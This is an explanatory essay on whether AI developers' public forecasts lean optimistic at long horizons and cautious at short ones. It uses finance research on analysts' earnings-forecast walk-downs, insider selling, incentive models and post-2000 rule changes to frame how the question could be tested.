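# Do AI developers overstate distant capabilities and understate near-term ones? Incentives, forecast horizon and the record of public claims

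## What does it mean for a forecast's bias to depend on its horizon?

AI developers may be too optimistic about what AI will do years from now and too cautious about what they will ship within weeks. A developer here is a company that builds frontier AI models (the most capable of their day), such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a person who speaks for one. Developers' chief executives name years for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and their researchers hint at the next model. Other people act on these statements. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent and can make regulation look more urgent, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND.

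The hypothesis is modelled on a pattern in finance. In the 1990s, analysts' forecasts of company earnings tended to be too high at the start of the year and slightly too low by the end. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) calls this decline the walk-down. A beatable forecast is one low enough for the company to exceed.

Nobody has yet run a large test of whether AI developers do the same, but there is some reason to look. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed experts about the future of AI, and the vast majority of their answers fell far short of what AI company leaders say about imminent superintelligence. Only some of these forecasts are independent, meaning made by people with no financial stake in a developer, because the panel includes people who work in the AI industry. The gap also shows only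 that at least one group is wrong, and finding out which requires comparing the forecasts with outcomes.

### Horizon, error and bias

The forecast horizon is the time between a statement and the date it is about. If an executive says in January that a model will come out in March, the horizon is two months. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the "time horizon", which is something else: the length of task that an AI system can complete.)

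The signed error is the size of a miss, with a plus or minus sign to show its direction. For quantities, the textbook chapter *Error measures* subtracts the outcome from the forecast, so the error is positive when the forecaster expected too much. Many statements about AI concern dates. For these, the signed error is the actual date minus the predicted date, so that a positive error still means the forecast was too optimistic. If someone predicts a system for June and it arrives in October, the signed error is +4 months. If it arrives in April, the error is −2 months, which means the forecast was too pessimistic. The sign convention can differ in the finance literature. Richardson and colleagues subtract the forecast from the actual earnings, so optimistic forecasts fall below zero in their charts.

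A forecast is optimistic here if it predicted more capability, or earlier arrival, than occurred, regardless of whether the outcome is good for people. It is pessimistic if it predicted less capability or later arrival. An executive who warns that a dangerous superintelligence will arrive within two years has therefore made an optimistic forecast if it takes five.

Bias is an average signed error that stays away from zero over many forecasts, so a single miss is little evidence of it. Forecasts can be inaccurate without being biased. If half of someone's predicted dates are six months too early and the other half are six months too late, their average error is zero, even though every date is off by six months.

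An average can also hide a bias. Suppose a developer makes four forecasts, two of them 24 months ahead and two of them 4 months ahead (the numbers are invented):

| Forecast | Months until the predicted date (horizon) | Months until the event happened | Signed error in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 28 | +4 |
| B | 24 | 26 | +2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| D | 4 | 2 | −2 |

The developer's two distant forecasts have an average error of +3 months, and the two near ones average −2.5 months. This is horizon bias, meaning bias whose size or direction changes with the forecast horizon. Pooling the four forecasts hides it because the errors nearly cancel, averaging +0.25 months, or about a week.

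Measuring errors in months can also be slightly misleading. An error of +3 months is an eighth of a 24-month wait, while −2.5 months is more than half of a 4-month wait, so the near forecasts in the table are much worse in proportion to the wait. Near forecasts also have little room to be pessimistic, because a future event cannot happen before the forecast is made. A four-month forecast can be at most four months too late, but it can be too early by any amount.

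A forecast's bias can depend on its horizon without changing sign. Richardson and colleagues found that analysts in the late 1980s were optimistic throughout the year but became less so as it went on. The hypothesis about AI developers is more demanding because it requires the bias to change sign, with developers overstating distant capabilities and understating near-term ones.

These errors can be measured only once the forecast is resolved, meaning that somebody has judged, by a stated rule, whether and when the event happened. Until the event happens, the forecast is unresolved and we know only the minimum wait. If a developer promised something for the end of 2024 and it is still missing at the end of 2026, the error is at least +24 months and growing. A forecast for 2030 can be resolved in 2026 only if the event came early, so every resolved one counts as pessimistic. Counting only resolved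 forecasts would therefore make people who made distant forecasts look more cautious than they were.

### What the developer is talking about

The four forecasts in the table could all be about the same kind of event, but developers' real statements are often about different kinds, so it helps to identify the event in each one.

Some forecasts are about AI in general. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, one of the many claims that *2025 in AI predictions* collects and grades. Taken at face value, this covers other companies' models and programmers, so Anthropic could not make it true alone. It also had a short horizon, so a general forecast is not necessarily a distant one.

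Other statements describe a model that the developer has built but not released. In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced, in a thread that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI was reporting a result rather than forecasting one, but for everyone else the announcement was a clue to what products might do later.

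Wei's thread also dealt with release dates, which are a separate matter. He wrote that GPT-5 was coming "soon", but that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for "several months". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "many months" and explained that he wanted to "set accurate expectations", in a post that a commenter on Redwood Research's blog quotes. Another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, later promised a "much better version" of the medal-winning model in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. Tworek's promise combines a claim about capability with a claim about timing, and either could turn out wrong without the other.

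Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. They note that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The gap between these stages varies, so a scorer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of years. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity in American manufacturing, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

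Careless scoring can make accurate forecasts look too optimistic at long horizons and too cautious at short ones, which is the pattern the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a developer correctly says that a capability will exist in three years, but a critic scores the claim by the date the public can use it, six months after that. The developer then looks six months too optimistic. Suppose the developer also correctly says that its next product will lack the capability, but the critic compares this claim with the stronger model in the laboratory. The developer then looks too cautious.

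### Predictions and targets

A prediction states what will probably happen, while a target is a goal that the speaker can work towards. Forecasting textbooks repeatedly warn against confusing the two. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals* defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible with all the information available, and goals as what you would like to have happen. It adds that people often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic. The textbook chapter *Why does forecasting fail?* gives the phrase "we need to hit the forecast" as a symptom of the confusion, since the phrase treats what should be an honest assessment as a target.

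In the autumn of 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported these as aims and included Altman's caveat that "We may totally fail at this goal". A reporter at The Information, writing about the same plans, credited OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with a "very specific prediction", so the same dates were reported as both a target and a forecast.

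On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its "research intern" goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Scored as a prediction, this is a forecast with a horizon of nearly a year and a signed error of about zero. Scored as a target, it is much harder to read. OpenAI picked the date, put its own people and computers to work on the goal, and did the measuring. Altman's caveat also gives no probability. If he privately put the chance of success at one in four, the goal was ambitious and his company did better than he expected. If he put it at nine in ten, the goal was a beatable one. The signed error is zero in both cases. What the error of a target measures is mostly how ambitious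 the target was and how hard the company tried, which is interesting, but is not a test of anyone's beliefs about the future. (The 2028 goal, which OpenAI has kept, is unresolved.)

Roughly, missing a target means failing, while missing a prediction means being wrong. Altman's "totally fail" fits a target. The distinction blurs because developers can help make their own predictions come true. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a roadmap for the whole industry, and Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A developer's statement about its own release date is close to self-fulfilling in this sense, far more so than a statement about all the world's programmers.

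Even a plain prediction can leave unclear how confident the forecaster is. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) observes that one person may name the year in which human-level AI becomes more likely than not, while another may name the year in which it becomes almost certain. They might give very different dates even if they agree about everything.

### Sincere error, incentives and lies

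Developers could be entirely honest even if their distant predictions turn out to be too optimistic. Large construction projects have a long history of overly optimistic forecasts, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) discusses delusion, honest mistakes and bad luck as causes, alongside deception and strategic manipulation.

Selection can also produce this bias, even if no one shades the truth. People who become experts in AI were probably hopeful about it to begin with, and predictions of early dates are more likely to be published. AI Impacts guessed that drawing on optimistic experts moves the median prediction of human-level AI about two decades earlier, and that using voluntary statements instead of surveys moves it less than one decade earlier. Those guesses date from a time when typical predictions were much further off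 than they are now, so the sizes would not carry over, though the mechanism would.

Incentive-driven bias is the part of a forecast's bias that exists because the speaker gains from the forecast being heard, not because the speaker believes it. If the same person with the same information would make a different forecast with nothing to gain, the difference is incentive-driven. A founder who started an AI company because she expected AGI soon would still say so with nothing at stake. Her forecast may be badly biased, and investors may have backed her because of it, but the bias is not incentive-driven in this sense.

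Incentives can bias a forecast without the forecaster lying. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a speaker lies by telling another person something the speaker believes is false, intending that person to believe it. A sincere prediction that fails is therefore not a lie. Neither is silence, or a true statement chosen to mislead, which philosophers call a palter.

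Developers can bias a forecast through emphasis, without saying anything false. An executive who thinks AGI will most likely arrive in 2032 can sincerely tell investors that it "could come as early as 2028", choosing the end of his range that suits the occasion. A company that expects to release a model in five weeks can say "in the coming months". If incentives do bias developers' public forecasts, much of the bias probably takes this form, which makes it hard to detect.

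### The three claims inside the hypothesis

For the hypothesis to be true, three claims have to hold together:

1. Developers' distant predictions lean optimistic, with an average signed error above zero.
2. Their near-term statements lean cautious, with an average signed error below zero.
3. Incentives cause the difference.

If developers are optimistic at every horizon, their bias is general optimism. If they are cautious about the next month but about right on the next decade, they dislike breaking promises. Evidence from one horizon is also a poor guide to the other. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who do well on short-term, well-specified questions may do badly on long-term, vague ones.

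The claim about incentives is the hardest to establish, because the same errors can have different causes. An engineer who sincerely believes in the technology but has often seen schedules slip would produce the same pattern of forecasts as a calculating executive. Richardson and colleagues faced a similar problem with the analysts they studied, whose early optimism might have come from a wish to please companies, a habit of covering companies they already liked, or simple over-optimism. They left that question open and instead tested whether the analysts' late pessimism was more common when a company or its managers were about to sell shares. A similar test on AI developers would need to compare developers who stand to gain different amounts from a forecast, or the same developer at times when its potential gains differ.

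## How do analysts' forecasts change as the result comes closer?

Sell-side analysts work for brokerages and investment banks and write research on listed companies for investors. Much of that research focuses on earnings per share, a company's profit divided by the number of its shares. American companies announce their earnings every quarter and every year, and an analyst can forecast a year's earnings long before the year ends and keep revising the forecast until the announcement.

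Earnings are a good place to look for horizon bias because many analysts forecast the same figure at many horizons, and the company reports the actual figure within weeks of a known date. Most researchers use I/B/E/S, a commercial database of analysts' individual dated forecasts and the earnings that companies later reported. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, found that the average analyst made 4.5 forecasts of each annual figure over about two years.

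### Measuring the errors

Richardson and colleagues used I/B/E/S forecasts from 1984 to 2001. They counted back from each company's announcement in blocks of 30 days and took the median of the forecasts that analysts had made in each block. This median is the consensus for that month. They compared it with actual earnings and divided the difference by the share price, because a miss of five cents means more for a $15 share than for a $150 one. In their worked example, the forecast is $1.15, the company earns $1.20 and its shares cost $15.10, so the forecast is too low by 0.33 percent of the share price. (The figures below reverse their sign, so that optimism is positive.)

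They also dropped errors larger than 10 percent of the share price because they thought many were probably mistakes in the data. This removed only 2.1 percent of the sample, but the dropped forecasts were too high by $1.20 on average, compared with four cents for the rest. If some of those misses were real, dropping them makes analysts look less optimistic than they were. A much looser cut-off gave similar results.

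### The 1980s and the 1990s

The 2004 article shows the month-by-month errors only in charts, but an earlier version, *The Walkdown to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2001), gives the numbers for 1983 to 1998, based on 681,413 forecasts. The table converts these errors into cents for a $30 share, which the authors treated as a typical price. Each cell gives the median error, with the mean in brackets.

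| Years | 12th month before the announcement | 6th month | 3rd month | Last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–85 | 12.9 (26.1) | 7.2 (18.9) | 2.1 (9.6) | 0.0 (4.8) |
| 1986–88 | 16.5 (35.4) | 8.1 (24.0) | 2.4 (14.1) | 0.9 (8.1) |
| 1989–91 | 17.4 (36.6) | 8.4 (24.0) | 1.5 (13.2) | 0.0 (7.5) |
| 1992–94 | 10.8 (27.6) | 2.7 (14.4) | 0.0 (6.0) | −0.9 (1.5) |
| 1995–98 | 2.4 (19.5) | 0.0 (10.2) | −0.9 (2.7) | −1.5 (−0.9) |

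In every period the forecasts started too high and came down. Before 1992 the median forecast ended at or just above the actual figure, but from 1992 it ended below it. The 2004 article, which had three more years of data, found that the median fell below the actual figure about two months before the announcement in 1992–94 and about three months before it from 1995.

Judged by the mean, analysts changed from optimism to pessimism in only one of the five periods, 1995–98, when the mean fell below zero in the last month by less than a cent. In the 1990s they more reliably gave the typical company a forecast it could beat by a penny. The mean and median differ this much because a minority of companies do far worse than expected, and their large misses pull the mean up.

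A company that beats its forecast by one cent has still beaten it, so Richardson and colleagues also counted how often the consensus was too high and how often it was too low. For announcements in 1995–98, the consensus a year ahead was too high more often than too low, by 8 percentage points. In the last month, it was too low more often, by 22 points. For announcements in 1986–88, it was too high more often at every horizon, by 30 points a year ahead and 6 points in the last month.

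The table also shows that the median error a year ahead shrank from about 17 cents in 1989–91 to about 2 cents in 1995–98. "Too high, then too low" therefore does not fully describe the later years, when pessimism close to the result was strongest. The typical early forecast in those years was nearly right, although the average one was still about 20 cents too high.

Richardson and colleagues checked whether the change could be an artefact. Because the number of companies in the database grew substantially over these years, they repeated the analysis with only the companies present throughout and found a similar pattern. Dividing the errors by the company's assets instead of its share price made little difference. They also found the same drift within single quarters, using two-week blocks.

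### Companies whose insiders are about to sell

The most distinctive part of the 2004 article compares companies with each other. For 53,653 company-quarters, Richardson and colleagues looked at whether a company's directors and officers were net sellers of its shares in the 20 trading days after the announcement. They were in about two-thirds of cases. Where insiders went on to sell, the company had met or beaten the last consensus forecast 66 percent of the time. Where they did not, it had done so 54 percent of the time. (Forecasts that were exactly right count as beatable in these figures.)

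They then looked only at quarters in which the first forecast was too high, and measured how often the last one was low enough for the company to meet or beat. This happened in 27 percent of those quarters with insider selling and 21 percent of those without. The difference is statistically significant, but most forecasts that started the quarter too high also ended it too high. The figures imply that only about a fifth of all the forecasts that companies met or beat had started too high, and that the rest were low enough from the start.

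The walk-down is more common over a full year than over a quarter because more forecasts start too high. More than 70 percent of consensus forecasts were too high at the start of the fiscal year, compared with fewer than half at the start of a quarter. The 2001 version followed annual forecasts for a much smaller group of companies between 1994 and 1998. When insiders were about to sell, 65 percent of the forecasts that started too high ended low enough to beat.

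Companies with selling insiders also tend to be larger, faster-growing and more profitable, so a raw comparison could mislead. Richardson and colleagues used a regression to separate these influences. It estimates how the size and direction of a forecast's error vary with several things at once:

- whether insiders were net sellers after the announcement;
- how many new shares the company issued in that quarter and in the next, relative to its market value;
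- the company's size, its growth prospects and whether it made a profit;
- the calendar year and the number of months left until the announcement.

All else equal, insider selling was associated with a forecast that was lower relative to actual earnings by about 0.18 percent of the share price. The authors calculate that a company with a share price of 30 times its earnings would beat its forecast by about 5 percent more if its insiders were selling. In a second regression, on whether the company met or beat the forecast, insider selling raised the probability by 21 percent. Issuing new shares in the next quarter worth a tenth of the company's market value raised it by 3 percent. Forecasts also became more pessimistic as the announcement approached and over the years, in line with the table.

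Because the trades came after the announcements, some insiders may simply have sold when good news raised their company's share price. The regression on forecasts that started too high partly addresses this, since a company that earned less than analysts first expected did not have unexpectedly good news over the quarter as a whole. Insider selling still raised the probability of a switch to a beatable forecast by 21 percent in that regression. The evidence on new shares is weaker, because the link between share issues and the switch was significant in the quarterly data of 2004, but Richardson and colleagues found no significant link in the annual data of 2001.

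### After the rule changes of 2000 and 2003

Regulators later set out to change the market described above. Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD), which took effect in October 2000, stopped American companies from giving important information to favoured analysts before everyone else. In the Global Research Analyst Settlement, announced in December 2002 and completed in April 2003, ten large investment banks agreed to pay $1.435 billion for failing to deal with their analysts' conflicts of interest. Related rules cut the link between analysts' pay and their employers' investment-banking business.

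Hovakimian and Saenyasiri compared forecasts before, between and after the two changes, using 7,315 companies and fiscal years from 1996 to 2006. They included forecasts made up to two years ahead, where optimism is easier to see. The mean error was 1.72 percent of the share price before Regulation FD, 1.97 percent between the two changes and 0.41 percent after the settlement. About two years before the end of fiscal 2002, the median forecast was too high by 2.3 percent of the share price. For fiscal 2004 to 2006, the median error stayed within 0.3 percent at every horizon, leaving hardly any walk-down in the typical forecast.

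The middle period includes the 2001 recession, when a collapse in earnings made earlier forecasts look too optimistic. After adjusting for economic growth and for differences between companies and analysts, Hovakimian and Saenyasiri estimated that the mean error was 0.24 points lower after Regulation FD and 0.96 points lower after the settlement than in the years before Regulation FD.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the settlement itself. Several new rules came in within months of each other, and Hovakimian and Saenyasiri say their effects cannot be separated. Analysts at the twelve banks that eventually settled changed no more than analysts elsewhere. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri suggest that other firms feared similar investigations and that the related rules applied to everyone. That is plausible, but it leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The economy also grew steadily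 in the years after the settlement. A regression can adjust for growth, but it cannot show how analysts working under the new rules would have done in a recession.

Other researchers found that parts of the pattern persisted or grew. Heflin, Kross and Suk (2015) found that after Regulation FD, managers used public forecasts more often to guide expectations down, especially where analysts were optimistic. Serafeim, Wu and a co-author (2017) studied analysts who cover banks and so may be forecasting a future employer's earnings. For banks that might hire them, these analysts' first forecasts of the year were relatively optimistic and their last ones relatively pessimistic. They did not do this for banks unlikely to hire them, and the difference grew after the settlement.

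### Who is in the average

A consensus can fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose three analysts forecast $1.10 in January, and three more, who are gloomier, publish their first forecasts of $0.95 in September. The consensus drops from $1.10 to about $1.03. If the company earns $1.05, analysts as a group appear to have walked their forecast down from too high to too low, although nobody has revised anything. (The numbers are invented.)

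Analysts' earnings forecasts become less optimistic on average as the announcement approaches. *Analyst Pessimism and Forecast Timing (Digest Summary)* (Joshi, 2013) summarises a study of 14,240 analysts and 9,512 companies between 1989 and 2010. The researchers compared analysts who first forecast a company's annual earnings in the last six months before the announcement with analysts who had started earlier and were now revising their forecasts. The latecomers were more pessimistic than the early starters at the same point in the year. According to Joshi, this difference explains a significant part of the fall in average optimism, and the effect was stronger after Regulation FD.

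Patatoukas, Yezegel and Zeng (2021), in *On the Origins of Forecast Walk-Downs*, found that professional economists' forecasts of American GDP growth also start too high and come down. The decline remained when they kept only the economists who had forecast a given quarter at every horizon, so changes in who is forecasting do not seem to fully explain walk-downs, at least outside company earnings.

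The cleanest way to deal with the problem is to follow each analyst separately. Jensen, Plumlee and Yohn (2022), in *Understanding Analyst Behavior*, did this with data from 2002 to 2017. They compared an analyst's first and last forecast of a company's earnings for the year, in 182,712 cases, and sorted them into four groups. (An exact hit counts as too high here, which is the opposite of the earlier convention.)

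| First forecast | Last forecast | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Too low | 23.6% |
| Too high | Too high | 24.5% |
| Too low | Too low | 39.6% |
| Too low | Too high | 12.3% |

Fewer than a quarter of the cases were full walk-downs, and more than half of the first forecasts were already too low. The average forecast still fell from 10.3 percent above reported earnings to 1.2 percent above. Jensen and colleagues explain that first forecasts that were too high missed by 38 percent of earnings on average, while those that were too low missed by 15 percent. Both groups became more accurate, but the high forecasts had larger errors to correct, so their revisions had more effect on the average. Walking down was also not a fixed habit, since only 28 percent of the analysts who did it for a company in a given year had done it for the same company the year before.

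Jensen and colleagues conclude that the walk-down is not pervasive, and note that chance alone would put a quarter of the cases in each group. That benchmark is too crude, since an analyst who starts far too high will often end too high as well. Comparing the two kinds of switch is more informative. Of the forecasts that began too high, 49 percent ended too low, while only 24 percent of those that began too low ended too high. By the end, 63 percent of forecasts were too low. So individual analysts did lean towards beatable forecasts late in the year, but most of the forecasts that ended too low had also begun too low.

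Their data also cast doubt on the simple account that managers persuade optimistic analysts to lower their forecasts. When managers published their own guidance between an analyst's first and last forecasts, 22.9 percent of analysts went from too high to too low, compared with 24.1 percent when managers gave no guidance. The share who stayed too low throughout was higher with guidance, at 46 percent against 34 percent without it.

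### Managers forecasting their own results

Managers who forecast their own company's earnings are a closer parallel to AI developers discussing their next model than outside analysts are, because managers have inside information and some control over the outcome.

*Walk Ups versus Walk Downs* (Cohen, Marcus and colleagues, 2013) examined 19,676 quarterly earnings forecasts that American companies issued between 2001 and 2011. The forecasts showed little bias overall. The median forecast was too low by 0.04 percent of the share price, while a few forecasts that were far too high pulled the mean up to 0.03 percent too high. Each of these errors is about a cent on a $30 share. The analysts' forecasts showed the same pattern of a slightly low median and a mean raised by a few large errors.

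Cohen and colleagues mainly examined whether managers who forecast above the analysts' consensus were less reliable than those who forecast below it. They describe the difference in bias as trivial and say that Rogers and Stocken found the same in 2005. But the correlations they report imply that forecasts above the consensus were too high by about 0.2 percent of the share price on average, or six cents on a $30 share, while the remaining forecasts were too low by two or three cents. Six cents is a lot for a single quarter, so the difference does not seem trivial. It need not mean that the managers were deliberately distorting their forecasts, because an estimate above everyone else's is more likely than most to be an overestimate.

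In the same slides, Cohen and colleagues split managers' forecasts of their own quarterly earnings into five groups by the number of days left until the announcement. Forecasts below the consensus became more accurate as the date approached, with a typical error of 0.40 percent of the share price in the earliest group and 0.25 percent in the latest. For forecasts above the consensus, the typical error fell only from 0.66 to 0.61 percent. The average error, which measures bias, can be worked out for each group from the two measures of spread in the slides. It was between 0.15 and 0.27 percent for the high forecasts and no more than about 0.10 percent for the low ones, and neither changed steadily with the horizon. Managers' forecasts therefore do not show the analysts' walk-down, although these horizons are much shorter than the ones at which analysts are most optimistic.

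Managers also choose when to issue forecasts. Their forecasts cover fewer than a fifth of the company-quarters in the wider sample, and 49 percent of them were below the analysts' consensus, while 39 percent were above it. Cohen and colleagues describe the walk-down hypothesis as the claim that managers are quicker to correct analysts who expect too much than analysts who expect too little. A manager who does this can lower expectations to a beatable level while making only accurate forecasts.

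## Why would anyone lean high far out and low close in?

The usual explanation for the walk-down is that managers like it and analysts gain by pleasing managers. Managers' preferences depend on when they can sell their shares. Companies usually let executives sell only after an earnings announcement, to avoid the appearance of illegal insider trading. Beating the last forecast raises the share price at that moment, and so do high forecasts for the coming year. Executives who want to sell therefore prefer pessimistic forecasts just before an announcement and optimistic ones just after it, as Ke and Yu (2006) explain in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management and Survival*.

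Analysts have their own reasons to go along. Before Regulation FD, managers could give favoured analysts private information, which made those analysts more accurate than their rivals. Brokerages earn commissions when clients trade, and those with an investment bank also earn fees when companies issue shares. Optimistic forecasts help bankers sell new shares at a high price, and they bring in more trades than pessimistic ones because few investors are willing to bet against a company.

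An analyst who is too optimistic a year ahead also has months to correct the forecast before anyone compares it with the result. Ke and Yu found that the accuracy of an analyst's last forecast of the year mattered more for keeping the job than that of the first. Just before the earnings announcement, clients want an accurate forecast and the company wants a low one, so a forecast that is a penny too low more or less satisfies both.

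### A small model of the incentive

A toy model makes this argument more precise. (It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.) A forecaster has an honest estimate of a company's earnings and adds a bias of *b* cents per share. The payoff is

payoff = *g* × *b* − ½ × *k* × *b*²

Here *g* is what the forecaster gains, in access, trading or attention, from each extra cent in the forecast. It is negative if the people who matter want a lower number. The penalty for being wrong grows with the square of the bias, so it is tiny for a small bias and heavy for a large one. *k* sets how steeply the penalty rises, and it is high when people are likely to compare the forecast with the result and hold a miss against the forecaster.

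The forecaster should keep increasing the bias, *b*, until the loss from adding a little more, *k* × *b*, equals the gain, *g*. The best bias is therefore *g*/*k*.

| Situation | *g* | *k* | Best bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the result | 2 | 0.5 | +4 cents |
| Just before the result | −1 | 2 | −0.5 cents |
| Just before the result, if *g* had stayed at 2 | 2 | 2 | +1 cent |

In the first row, a bias of 4 cents brings in 8 and costs 4, for a payoff of 4. A bias of 3 or 5 cents gives only 3.75.

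The last row shows that closer scrutiny can shrink a bias but can't reverse it. If the only change during the year were closer attention to accuracy, forecasts would come down towards the truth and stop there, as the typical forecast roughly did in the 1980s. Forecasts would end up too low only if somebody rewarded low forecasts.

The model leaves out honest mistakes, but adding them doesn't change the best bias if they are random and average zero. The expected squared error is then the variance of the mistakes plus *b*². The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best bias is still *g*/*k*. Analysts therefore have reason to bias their forecasts more for companies that are hard to forecast only if the difficulty also changes *g* or *k*, for example because nobody blames an analyst for missing an unpredictable result.

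### What happens to analysts who lean

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on analysts' pay, so they tracked moves between the ten or so most prestigious brokerages and the rest. In a typical year, among analysts with at least three years' experience, 2.7 percent of those outside the top group moved into it and 7.8 percent of those inside it moved out.

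The least accurate tenth of analysts were 62 percent more likely than others to move down and 52 percent less likely to move up. Among analysts of similar accuracy, the most optimistic tenth were 38 percent less likely to move down and 90 percent more likely to move up. Their chance of moving up was still only about 5 percent, compared with a baseline of 2.7 percent. The most pessimistic tenth suffered no clear penalty.

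"Optimistic" here means above the other analysts' average forecast, not above the actual earnings. Hong and Kubik also used only forecasts of year-end earnings made between January and July, so their results suggest that *g* is positive far out but leave open what happens close to the announcement. Optimism did more to protect analysts from moving down when their own brokerage had underwritten the shares they covered, which fits the bankers' motive.

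Ke and Yu looked at the whole path from first forecast to last in 228,904 cases between 1983 and mid-2000. They sorted analysts into the same four groups that Jensen and colleagues later used. Analysts whose forecasts went from too high to too low scored 6.5 points higher than the rest on a 0-to-100 scale that ranks analysts covering the same company by the accuracy of their last forecast.

These analysts were also less likely to be "fired", which Ke and Yu define as moving from a large brokerage to a small one or disappearing from the database. This happened to about 15 percent of analysts a year. An analyst one standard deviation more prone to walking forecasts down had a risk about 1 percentage point lower, or 1.45 points lower if the companies had heavy insider selling and unpredictable earnings. Being one standard deviation more accurate lowered the risk by 3.9 points, so accuracy still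 mattered much more. Both results also held at brokerages with no investment bank, which suggests that banking fees were not the whole reason.

The accuracy result may be partly built into the definitions. Suppose two analysts both start 20 cents too high, and then bad news arrives. One takes full account of it and ends a cent too low. The other reacts too slowly and ends 8 cents too high. Only the first counts as having walked the forecast down, and she is also more accurate, even if management did nothing to help her. Ke and Yu report that the result survives an adjustment for the size and direction of the analyst's first or last error, which weakens this objection. The link with keeping one's job also holds among equally accurate analysts. But more than nine in ten of the "firings" were disappearances, and some of those analysts may have left for something better.

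The two studies disagree about plain optimism. Ke and Yu added a measure of forecasting above the consensus and found that analysts who did so were less accurate and more likely to be fired. The results differ possibly because the studies counted different events. Hong and Kubik looked at experienced analysts moving between brokerages, whereas most of the departures that Ke and Yu counted came in an analyst's first five years. Optimism might help established analysts advance without helping beginners.

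### What the company gains

In *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations*, Bartov, Givoly and Hayn (2000) used about 75,000 company-quarters from 1983 to 1997 to measure what a beatable forecast is worth to a company. A company that beats its forecast has often had a good quarter, so they compared companies whose earnings differed from the quarter's first forecast by the same amount.

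For example, suppose analysts begin the quarter expecting $1.00 a share from each of two companies, and both earn 95 cents. Analysts cut their forecast for the first company to 94 cents before the announcement, and it beats the forecast by a cent. They cut the second company's forecast only to 97 cents, and it misses by two cents. Both companies have the same overall error, five cents below the original forecast. Among companies with the same overall error, those that met or beat the last forecast had returns for the quarter almost 3 percentage points higher, on average, than those that missed it.

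The reason is that share prices responded about twice as strongly to the final surprise as to revisions made earlier in the quarter, with estimated effects of 1.54 and 0.73 per unit. Bad news therefore did less damage if it arrived before the announcement. In the example, the first company's revision of −6 cents and surprise of +1 give an estimated effect of −2.8, while the second company's revision of −3 and surprise of −2 give −5.3.

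This gives managers a good reason to want a low final forecast, but it doesn't mean investors were fooled. Bartov and colleagues looked for the later fall in share price that one would expect after an overreaction, and found none over the next three years. Companies that beat the last forecast also did better afterwards. Among companies that beat the first forecast, those that also beat the last one earned 5.7 percent on their assets the following year, while those that missed it earned 2.9 percent. Investors may have treated beating the forecast as a good sign. The data end before the rule changes of 2000 and 2003, so the reward may have changed since.

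### Why publish a distant forecast at all?

Analysts can also keep their distant forecasts private, and most do. According to *Long-Horizon Forecasts* (2024), almost all analysts estimate distant earnings for their own use, but in a given year only about half publish a forecast two years ahead, and 15 percent publish one three years ahead. The distant forecasts are 40 to 50 percent less accurate than the others, so publishing them damages an analyst's record.

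The analyst's employer gets publicity in return. A brokerage can show new clients a correct forecast that hardly anyone else made. Analysts at brokerages that depend more on publicity were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to publish forecasts at least three years ahead, which is about one and a half times the average rate. At those brokerages, analysts who published such forecasts were less likely to lose their jobs, but also less likely to move to a top brokerage.

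*Long-Horizon Forecasts* also weakens the claim that nobody checks distant forecasts. Analysts whose long-range forecasts were inaccurate were less likely to be promoted. In the model, *k* may be lower when the result is far off, but it isn't zero.

Seeking publicity explains why a forecaster would make early or extreme forecasts, but not why those forecasts would be too high, since a lone pessimist who turns out to be right also becomes famous. The theory behind the study, from Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), covers bold forecasts in either direction. Explaining optimism still requires the other motives, such as commissions and access to managers.

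### Explanations that don't need a reward for bias

Distant earnings are harder to forecast, and several researchers have tried to explain the walk-down by this difficulty. But difficulty alone would make forecasts less accurate in both directions. Bradshaw, Lee and Peterson (2016), in *The Interactive Role of Difficulty and Incentives in Explaining the Annual Earnings Forecast Walkdown*, propose that difficulty and incentives work together. When many outcomes are plausible, an analyst who wants to be optimistic can find respectable reasons to be. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and the analyst may sincerely believe the resulting forecast. Close to the announcement, forecasts of unpredictable earnings seem to be pessimistic instead, as one would expect if difficulty gives analysts more room to lean whichever way suits them.

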